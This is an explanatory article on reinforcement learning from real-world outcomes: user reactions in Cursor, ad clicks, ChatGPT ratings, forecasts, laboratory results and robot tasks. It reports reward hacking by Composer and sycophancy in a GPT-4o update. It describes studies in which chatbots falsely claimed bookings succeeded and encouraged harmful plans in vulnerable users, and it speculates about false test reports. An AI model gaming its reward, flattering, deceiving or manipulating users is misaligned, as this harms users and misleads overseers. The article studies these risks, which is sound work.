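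Another risk, identified in an older safety argument, is that a live reward gives an agent reason to influence whoever determines its score. A user who believes the work is finished sends fewer complaints, so a confident but false report that all the tests passed could raise the reward. Cursor hasn't reported anything like this, and both hacks it describes exploited its record-keeping rather than deceiving users. Still, an agent that works for hours before reporting back would have more opportunity to mislead users, because its work would be harder to check.

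### How much of the training is live

Real-time RL can improve a model only after other training has made it good, because people won't use a bad coding agent, and without users there is no feedback. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano says that Cursor first trains Composer in simulation to reason and use tools. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplies part of the computing infrastructure, calls real-time RL "the cherry on top". Cassano hopes it will one day be a much larger part of the training.

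The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training that comes before that stage. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. It continued pretraining the model on a large dataset, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated Cursor sessions. Each session runs on its own virtual machine with the same tools as the real product, and a single cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines. The model makes several attempts at each task, and Cursor can save and copy the state of a machine partway through. The machines reach the internet through a service that limits their effects on the outside world.

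The rewards in these sessions depend on whether the code is correct, concise and well written. Cursor adds smaller rewards for style and communication, and penalties for habits such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also watches for new bad habits and sometimes adds a reward to counter them. At one stage, for example, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. Some of these qualities matter because users care about them, but Cursor's graders score them without a user present.

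Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on CursorBench, and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. The pretraining and simulated sessions described in the report produced that gain. It can't be compared directly with a 2.28% rise in persistent edits, which is a different measure on an older model, but it leaves little doubt that pretraining and simulated sessions improve the model more than training on user reactions does.

Later releases have expanded the simulated part. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports that the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. For some of them, an agent deletes a feature from a working project, and the model being trained has to rebuild it until the tests pass. Composer 2.5 found ways around these tasks too, in one case decoding a leftover cache file to recover the description of a deleted function. Cursor also began giving feedback on particular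 steps. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the software inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point, measures how the model's probabilities change, and trains the model to behave that way without the reminder. This helps with long sessions, where one mistake among hundreds of actions barely affects the final reward.

Cursor then began training models jointly with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which show how programmers work and how agents behave in real projects. But the reinforcement learning used environments that agents had built to engineers' specifications. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of tasks, graded by programs and models, with attempts that can run for many hours. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer training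 run than for its predecessor, Grok 4.6, with more weight on problems that take many hours. None of the announcements from Composer 2.5 onwards mentions rewards from live users, so it is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour cycle.

Cursor has certainly kept using user feedback in another way, to help decide what its models practise. In a 2026 talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson describes two loops. In the outer loop, Cursor uses ratings, comments and A/B tests to find where a model is weak, then designs harder tasks and better benchmarks. In the inner loop, the model practises on those tasks and earns rewards for results such as passing tests. DeepSeek similarly rebuilds its employees' failures as training environments. In both cases, the model's score doesn't come from people's reactions.

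Apart from the use of approval ratings in chat, no larger laboratory appears to have announced a training loop like Composer's. Alibaba comes closest. In *The Verification Horizon*, its Qwen team calls users the most faithful judges of whether an agent did what they wanted, and reports that training on their feedback raised a model's score on one private benchmark by 13.3 percentage points. But the team trains on stored records of past conversations and doesn't release a new version every few hours to see how people respond. GitHub had access to the same kind of reactions as Cursor when it trained a new model for Copilot's suggestions, but *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a different reward. The model makes eight attempts at each stored example, and an attempt earns 1 if it passes a set of validation checks and 0 if it doesn't. Stored examples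 can also teach a model when to suggest nothing, which is the right response to 13,749 of the 65,914 examples in one of GitHub's data collections.

### A short wait and one person's verdict

On the five questions, both of Cursor's models differ from agents trained in copied applications:

| | Tab | Composer, real-time RL |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the actions take effect? | In the user's own file, if the user accepts | In the user's own project and on their computer |
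| What does the grader read? | Whether the user accepted the suggestion | Signals from the user's reactions and the agent's edits; Cursor keeps the formula secret |
| Can the system be reset? | No; the user has moved on | No; each request gets one attempt |
| How long is the wait? | Probably seconds, then up to two hours to gather data for the next update | Usually under an hour, within a five-hour cycle |
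| Does the reward depend on a change the agent caused? | Yes, though it also depends on the user's habits | Yes, mixed with the difficulty of the request and the user's patience |

These are live-outcome rewards, since no answer key or database in a sandbox determines them. But each comes from one person's reaction, usually within an hour, and Cursor can use it because it arrives so soon. Longer tasks will make that harder. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and hear from users only every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer but more informative, because users would be judging finished work. At the time of the interview, Cursor was still trying to shorten its training cycle, but Cassano expects that longer tasks will later force the company to lengthen it. A week-long project would test an agent much better than a single edit, but the user would still judge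 it before anyone knew how well the software worked in use.

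## Rewards from advertising clicks, approval ratings and news events

Composer learned from programmers who had just used its code. Three other rewards come from outside the laboratory: clicks on Facebook advertisements, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and the outcomes of events in the news. Meta trained its advertising model on predicted clicks, and OpenAI probably did much the same with ratings. Forecasting models are scored on what actually happened, but their forecasts normally don't affect the outcome.

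### How Meta turned clicks into a reward

Facebook advertisers can ask Meta's Text Generation tool for alternatives to their ad text, then choose up to five versions to run. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, learned by imitating rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained to write text that more people would click on. AdLlama has 7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

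A click rate means little until an ad has had thousands of views, so Meta couldn't easily test every training attempt on the public. It used old results instead. Advertisers had often tried several texts of their own for one ad while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. Meta paired up such texts, each with at least 2,000 views, and labelled the one with the higher click rate as the better. About 7 million pairs went into training a reward model, which gives each text a score *r*. Meta fitted the scores to this formula:

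probability that text A beats text B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

If a bookshop's two texts score 1.2 and 0.8, the first should win about 60% of the time.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy is low partly because the labels are noisy. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and each has 2,000 views, the better one will have the higher measured click rate only about 64% of the time.

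Meta then trained AdLlama to rewrite ads, using the reward model to score each attempt. It deducted points for length and for drifting too far from the starting model. The scores rose reliably, but the text eventually became repetitive or irrelevant because AdLlama had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on separate data, and a small set of human judgements to decide which version to keep.

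### What the test on advertisers measured

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only by imitation. The advertisers created about 640,000 versions of their ads. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for this gain, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions, a sign that they liked its suggestions.

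Clicks are a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to give a reliable signal. Suppose an honest ad brings 31 clicks and three sales per 1,000 views, while an ad that exaggerates a discount brings 33 clicks and two sales. A reward based on clicks favours the exaggerated ad, which will also look like an improvement in a test that measures clicks.

Jiang and colleagues describe AdLlama's training as a single round of offline reinforcement learning, meaning that the model learned from stored data, without live clicks on its own texts. Its reward therefore resembles the learned preference scores in DeepSeek-R1's last training steps, although it draws on the behaviour of many thousands of people. For a live-outcome reward, Meta would have to run AdLlama's new texts, count the clicks, update the model and repeat, in a cycle like the one Cursor used for Composer. Even then, the clicks would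 cover only the texts that advertisers chose to run.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

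OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI scores responses during reinforcement learning with several weighted signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nobody had rated the new responses that GPT‑4o wrote during training, so OpenAI presumably used a model to predict the ratings.

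This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the reward is a weighted average of the existing signals and the predicted rating:

| Response | Existing signals | Predicted rating | Reward with 20% weight on ratings | Reward with 40% weight on ratings |
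|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

In this invented example, flattery earns more reward than the alternative once ratings make up more than a third of the total. A developer could raise the weight on ratings from 20% to 30% without seeing a problem, then cause one with the next small increase.

OpenAI doesn't give the actual reward weights, but its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides the user ratings, the changes involved fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. It is therefore unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

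The update had also passed most of its checks. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to trust the users. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new reward was designed to improve those ratings, so the experts' impressions were a more independent check.

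OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems such as deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, a trial phase for volunteers and announcements of small updates. These measures make it easier to catch a bad model. OpenAI also planned to change the feedback used in training by giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that users like at first but later regret, though the reward would take longer to arrive and would still depend on how users felt.

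### How to score a forecast

A forecaster can be scored on facts that don't depend on anyone's approval. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model to estimate the probability *p* that an event would happen. Its reward was

reward = −(*p* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared error is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%:

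| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

An honest forecast earns the highest reward on average. If the true chance is *q*, the average reward is −(*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is highest, at zero, when the forecast *p* equals *q*, and the second term doesn't depend on the forecast. A rule that gives honest forecasts the highest average reward is called a proper scoring rule.

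The group-relative rule can spoil this property when it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the true chance is 10%, and half the attempts in a group say 0% while the other half say 10%. The advantage of the attempts that say 0% is then:

| | Reward minus group mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Event doesn't happen (90% of the time) | +0.005 | +1 |
| Event happens (10% of the time) | −0.095 | −1 |
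| Average | −0.005 | +0.8 |

The division makes a disastrous error count no more than a tiny success, so the model learns to forecast 0%, whereas training without the division correctly moves it away from 0%. Turtel and colleagues saw this effect under the standard rule, where 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When they dropped the division, the share was 7.9%. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes, where dividing can make forecasts too cautious as well as too bold.

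### Learning from events that have already happened

Most training on predicting news events uses past events. *OpenForecaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that waiting for future events would delay feedback by weeks or more. A language model's training data ends at a certain date, so developers can ask it to predict later events whose outcomes they already know.

Turtel and colleagues used 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people trade contracts on real events, and another 100,000 that software had generated. The model, which had 14 billion parameters, saw news headlines from before the date of each forecast. The researchers then tested it on 1,265 later questions, combining seven forecasts for each:

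| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| The model after training | 0.190 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 |

Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the model and the market. In a simulation that bought one share on every question, the trained model made $52 on $433 of bets, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all its profit came from questions that the market priced near even, between 40% and 60%. The simulation allowed one cent per share for fees and price movements, but a real trader might have paid more.

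In a successor paper, *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a harsher reward, the logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the actual outcome. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong scores ln 0.01, or about −4.6, compared with −0.98 under the Brier reward. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247, barely better than always saying 50%, to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Training also reduced the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and the real frequencies from about 22 percentage points to 10.

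The forecasting company Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the harsher rule, possibly because the Brier score limits the penalty. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Mantic reports that training with the Brier score improved an open OpenAI model's forecasts on Metaculus questions from worse than those of all the leading general models to marginally better. The model relied on research that other agents had collected in advance, and it gained less than half as much from training when it had neither that research nor Mantic's forecasting tools.

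In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) had the forecaster do its own searching during training. This allows reward hacking, because an agent asked about last month's election could look up the winner. To prevent this, the researchers blocked prediction-market sites, removed pages and lines dated after the forecast, and had a language model check the rest for clues. They made the test hard by choosing questions on which the market was undecided and hiding its prices. On 265 new questions, the trained agent scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, so the agent's narrow lead over Opus 4.5 is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

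One event can also provide several training tasks. Ye and colleagues asked their agent about the same event on different dates, each time giving it only the news available by then. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks, and the agent learned more than it did from one date per event.

### Waiting for tomorrow's news

When a model forecasts a past event, the developer already has the outcome on file, so the reward works like a checked-answer reward, even though the answer came from a real event. In their 2026 study, Turtel and colleagues used a language model to determine outcomes from later news, so some of the stored answers may be wrong.

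*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with live-outcome rewards. The agents forecast events that hadn't happened yet, so they couldn't look up the answers. At eight each evening, the system selected 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F. The agent searched the web and made four forecasts for each question. The next evening, the system collected the outcomes, calculated the Brier rewards and updated the model. Over eight days, three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

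Even with a delay of only one day, Han and colleagues discarded about 36% of questions because late reports, postponements and cancellations meant their outcomes weren't available on schedule. That left roughly 1,300 graded forecasts a day. The system found about 2,000 questions a day before selection, so it could have used more of them, but questions about the next day leave out slower events such as wars and court cases.

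Forecasting avoids the limit of one attempt per request that Cursor faced. Forecasts don't change the event, so one outcome can be used to grade any number of them, and the group-relative rule works without a reset.

### Observing an outcome and influencing it

On the five questions, the training setups compare as follows:

| | AdLlama | GPT-4o's ratings signal | Forecasts of past events | FutureWorld |
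|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the actions take effect during training? | Only in the model's text | Only in the model's text, as far as OpenAI describes | In the model's text and, for some agents, searches | In live searches, which only read |
| What does the grader read? | The ad text, to predict clicks | The response, probably to predict a rating | The forecast and a stored outcome | The forecast and the next day's outcome |
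| Can the system be reset? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but all forecasts share one outcome |
| How long is the wait? | Until the text is complete | Until the response is complete | Until the forecast is complete | About a day |
| Does the reward depend on a change the agent caused? | No, but it predicts one | No, but it predicts one | No | No |

The last row matters most for safety. A forecaster can improve its score only by moving its forecast closer to the truth, because the forecast doesn't affect the event. An advertising model or chatbot earns its reward by predicting how people will react and, after release, by causing that reaction. It can do this by writing more useful text, but also by misleading readers or exploiting their weaknesses. Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards include both kinds of signal.

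A forecaster loses this protection if people act on its forecasts. If a trusted model gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, depositors may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. The Brier reward would even favour such influence. For an event with probability *q*, an honest forecaster's average reward is −*q*(1 − *q*), which is −0.25 at 50% and −0.09 at 90%. A forecaster that could affect events would therefore gain by making them more predictable, whether or not the result was good for anyone. Training on past events can't teach a model to do this, because its forecasts can't change them.

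### Learning which users to manipulate

Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model might learn from users' approval. The researchers repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on conversations with users simulated by other language models. The training favoured responses the simulated users rated highly and discouraged those they rated badly.

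In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot refused to encourage them before training, but learned to do it within a few rounds.

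Few real people would reward that kind of encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting vulnerable to it. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Targeting even a small minority can raise the average reward. Suppose harmful encouragement earns +1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else, and sensible advice earns 0. Encouraging everyone would earn an average of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, but encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving the rest sensible advice would earn +0.02, slightly more than giving everyone sensible advice.

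Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves well in most conversations. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. Adding safety examples improved some test scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

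Williams and colleagues designed the simulated vulnerable users to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show how common such people are or how they would really respond. It does show that a model can learn through training to identify them, if they exist and the conversation reveals their vulnerability. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

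Later work with real users found milder problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly on predictions of whether users would leave a "Love" reaction. In a live test, giving these predictions moderate weight in training raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and giving them heavy weight raised it by 28%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be most open to influence. The version trained with the heavy weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond warmly to a goodbye.

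In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful. The sales gain is close to AdLlama's 6.7% increase in clicks, but click rates don't measure whether Meta's model also became less truthful. Advertisers read AdLlama's suggestions before running them and could reject false claims about their own products. That check would disappear if the model published its ads directly.

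## Rewards measured by laboratory instruments and robots

Physical results, such as whether a robot folded a shirt or how much a chemical reaction yielded, should be a more trustworthy reward than human approval, which a chatbot can win through flattery. But they are slow and expensive to collect. At least one developer, the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trains a model on physical results. Periodic Labs plans to do the same with experiments on new materials. OpenAI has connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, but apparently hasn't used the results to train it.

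### What Periodic Labs has published

Liam Fedus, who had led post-training at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led chemistry and materials research at Google DeepMind, launched Periodic Labs in 2025 with $300 million from investors. In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company promises AI scientists and automated laboratories for them to work in. One goal is to discover high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance.

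Periodic Labs has described nature as the reinforcement learning environment. An agent would propose a material, robots would make and measure it, and the measurement would supply the reward. *Investing in Periodic Labs*, a post by its backer a16z, contrasts these physical laboratories with simulated environments. According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, robots can now mix and grind powders into new materials and analyse the products cheaply and repeatably enough to run many experiments.

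Fedus explained the need for a laboratory in an October 2026 podcast, which the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 summarised in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). Published data on materials is poor because two groups can get different results from the same experiment, papers leave out important details, and hardly anyone publishes failures. If 20 laboratories try a recipe and only the two that succeed publish, a model trained on the literature will learn that the recipe always works. Periodic therefore records the hypothesis, procedure and result of each experiment, including the failures. It tried having scientists wear cameras, which they disliked, and settled on voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

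In mid-September 2026 Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, which has about a trillion parameters. Periodic trained it further on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns. X-rays bounce off the layers of atoms in a crystal at angles that depend on the spacing between the layers, so the pattern helps a chemist identify the material in a sample. Neon outperformed GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built.

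A model like this could become part of a grader, interpreting the pattern to decide whether an agent had succeeded in making a new material. But interpreting an experiment is a different skill from choosing one, and 机器之心 doesn't say whether Neon's training used reinforcement learning. If it did, the reward could have come from checking the model's answer against a structure that chemists had already identified. Periodic doesn't appear to have published a case of a model earning rewards from experiments that the model chose.

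### GPT-5's recipes for making protein

OpenAI worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs an automated laboratory in Boston, on cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins without living cells, in a mixture of DNA that encodes the protein, lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) and many salts, sugars and other chemicals. These ingredients interact, so the best combination is hard to predict.

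Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a cycle with four steps:

1. GPT-5 designs a plate with 384 tiny wells. A plate tests 78 recipes, with four copies of each, and the other wells hold controls and reference samples.
2. A program checks that the laboratory can physically carry out the design.
3. Robots mix the ingredients and leave them to react, usually for 20 hours. An instrument then measures how strongly each well glows, because the test protein is fluorescent.
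4. Software sends the measurements back to GPT-5, which analyses them, writes notes and designs the next plates.

Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates. GPT-5 designed 480 of those plates, with 29,527 recipes between them. The cheapest recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the protein it yields:

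previous record: $1,676 / 2.4 grams = $698 per gram

new recipe: about $1,283 / 3.04 grams = $422 per gram

Both GPT-5 and people contributed to this result. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost, and Ginkgo's standard protocol used less of both. At the published prices, this reduction accounts for more than four fifths of the saving per litre. GPT-5's main contribution was to find combinations of the other ingredients that produced more protein despite the smaller amounts of lysate and DNA. Ginkgo's staff also improved the DNA and lysate after the third round, just before GPT-5 received a computer, access to the web and the paper describing the previous record. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

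OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the record applies to one protein and one version of the method. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, only six yielded enough to show up on a standard test.

The experiment also tested, on a small scale, Silver and Sutton's objection to judging actions in advance. In the first three rounds, another language model acted as a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs before the laboratory ran them. Some of the best recipes came from designs with high scores and others from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without any scoring. The judge may still have helped by rejecting the worst designs, since the laboratory never ran those.

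### Results in the context and results in the weights

GPT-5 received its results as data files in its context, which left its weights unchanged. Smith and colleagues describe no training on the results. GPT-5 designed better recipes in the sixth round than in the first because it had more to read. A copy of the model without those files would start again from recipes like those of the first round. If OpenAI had trained the model on the results, they would influence every later use of it, even without the files.

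A model learning in context can learn from a single failure because it can read about what went wrong. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* describes a project in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon and another company's chemistry model, Maria, planned 384 experiments for a robotic laboratory. Nearly all contained two ingredients that were incompatible. Chemists identified the problem, and one experiment without the troublesome ingredient had worked. After they changed the ingredient and other conditions, 37 of the next 96 experiments succeeded, followed by six of the final seven. A pass-or-fail reward on the first 384 would have reinforced everything about the experiment that worked, including details irrelevant to its success.

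Updating a model's weights is better for building a lasting skill than supplying experience in its context. A model that had practised on hundreds of different laboratory problems might learn to vary one ingredient at a time, or to check for a faulty instrument, even on new problems. Context can't hold that much experience, and someone has to supply it again for each new session. Smith and colleagues write that their laboratory produced data at a scale "sufficient to support reinforcement learning", which would be a possible next step. GPT-5 acted on the physical world and received the results, but it was given no reward based on them.

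### How π∗0.6 learns from its own attempts

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence announced π∗0.6, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) compares the model's training to the way a person learns to build boxes, through instruction, coaching and practice.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π∗0.6*, trained the model to make espresso, assemble cardboard boxes and fold laundry, on robots with two arms. Each task takes 5 to 15 minutes. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by people. For each task, it then went through one or more rounds of practice:

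1. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator watches and takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A second model, like the critic that Tencent used, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain before the task is complete.
3. Software uses these predictions to label each stretch of movement positive or negative.
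4. The robot's model trains on all the movements, with the label as part of its input. When it works afterwards, the input always contains the positive label.

The reward is −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty if the attempt fails, so the robot does best by succeeding quickly. The label in the third step comes from the advantage of each stretch:

advantage = predicted steps remaining before − predicted steps remaining after − steps taken

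Suppose the prediction is 300 remaining steps when the robot starts to fold a sleeve. Fifty steps later it is 220, so the advantage is 300 − 220 − 50 = +30, meaning the robot is 30 steps ahead of what was expected. If an arm had instead crumpled the shirt and the prediction had risen to 400, the advantage would be −150. Stretches with an advantage above a threshold chosen for the task get the positive label. The operator's corrections always get it, which assumes the operator knew better than the robot.

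The model can also reuse attempts by its earlier versions, because it trains on both good and bad movements, each labeled. The group-relative rule needs new attempts by the current version, which would be wasteful when each one occupies a robot for several minutes. Amin and colleagues found that two other ways of learning from rewards produced slower or less successful robots on the same T-shirt data.

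With practice, the robot successfully completed more than twice as many tasks per hour on espresso and the most varied laundry as a version that had only imitated demonstrations of each task. It also failed about half as often. Much of the gain in completed tasks must have come from speed, because cutting a failure rate from 20% to 10%, for example, yields only an eighth more completed tasks if the robot works no faster. The trained robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours.

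The robot could also improve without an operator's corrections. Over two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts, its throughput rose by 50%. In another experiment, the researchers laid each shirt in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar in the wrong place. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

This is a live-outcome reward because a clock measures the time and a person labels each attempt by its physical result, such as a finished box or a folded shirt. But people still have to label attempts, correct mistakes and set out the next shirt. Physical Intelligence followed this system with π0.7 in April 2026. According to Claru, the model transferred skills, such as pouring, from one-armed to two-armed robots, with a success rate of about 60%. This is progress in applying skills to new hardware, but it doesn't show whether robots have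 become better at learning from their own attempts.

On the five questions, the three cases compare as follows:

| | GPT-5 at Ginkgo | π∗0.6 | Periodic's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the actions take effect? | In real mixtures | In real laundry, boxes and coffee | In real materials |
| What does the grader read? | No grader; GPT-5 reads the measured yields | The finished work, through a person's label, and the time taken | Presumably instrument readings |
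| Can the system be reset? | Yes, with fresh ingredients | Roughly, by hand | Yes, with fresh ingredients |
| How long is the wait? | Usually 20 hours, plus preparation | 5 to 15 minutes, then until the round ends | Probably hours or days |
| Does the reward depend on a change the agent caused? | There is no reward | Yes | Yes |

Physical experiments are easier to repeat than Cursor's live requests. A laboratory can try 78 recipes side by side under nearly the same conditions, so a training method could compare them directly.

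### How many attempts fit into a day

Even so, physical results arrive far more slowly than results from software. Kourabi and Patel report that infrastructure at Chinese developers can run more than 10,000 coding environments at once. If each attempt takes 20 minutes, 10,000 environments can complete 720,000 attempts a day. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a New York laboratory that can make and analyse more than 25 alloys a day. The table's last column shows how long each setting would take to match R1-Zero's 5.3 million graded attempts.

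| | Assumption | Results per day | Time for 5.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sandboxes | 10,000 at once, 20 minutes each | 720,000 | About a week |
| Four robots | 10 minutes per attempt, day and night | 576 | 25 years |
| Ginkgo's laboratory | 36,000 recipes in six months | About 200 | 73 years |
| Radical AI's laboratory | 25 alloys a day | 25 | 580 years |

A developer could buy more robots and equipment to run more plates at once, but that wouldn't shorten the reaction. If every update needs fresh results and the mixture has to react for 20 hours, the developer can make about one update a day. At that rate, R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would take 28 years. Silver and Sutton expect this kind of delay to slow an AI's efforts to improve itself.

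Measurements are also noisier than software tests. After Ginkgo's staff improved the equipment's precision, copies of the same recipe on a typical plate still varied by about 17%. With four copies of each recipe, the measured difference between two recipes has a standard error of about 12%, so a real improvement of 10% could easily go unnoticed. Reducing that error to 4% would take 36 copies of each recipe, which requires nine times as many wells.

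But some useful training runs are small enough for a laboratory. Tencent's T1 reached its best score after 110 updates of 512 attempts each, or about 56,000 attempts in all. Ginkgo's 36,000 recipes are nearly two thirds of that, so the claim that such a laboratory could support reinforcement learning is plausible. The main difference is that Tencent trained T1 on many different tasks, while almost all of Ginkgo's recipes were attempts to make one protein cheaply, so a model trained on them might learn little else.

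π∗0.6 needed even fewer attempts because it began with demonstrations and got feedback on every stretch of movement. At ten minutes each, 300 attempts would keep four robots busy for about 12 and a half hours.

### Simulators and learned predictions

Most developers who want millions of attempts will have to replace the experiment with a simulator, which calculates the result from the laws of physics, or a learned model, which predicts it from earlier results. SandboxAQ (2026) sells a learned model for catalysts, materials that speed up chemical reactions. The company says laboratories typically test fewer than 100 candidate catalysts a week. Its model, trained on 13.5 million physics calculations, estimates how strongly molecules stick to a surface and is up to 20,000 times faster than those calculations. Researchers can use it to rank thousands of candidates and test only the best in the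 laboratory. Periodic also uses simulations, although its investor contrasted its approach with simulated environments. Fedus chose materials partly because good simulators already exist for many of them.

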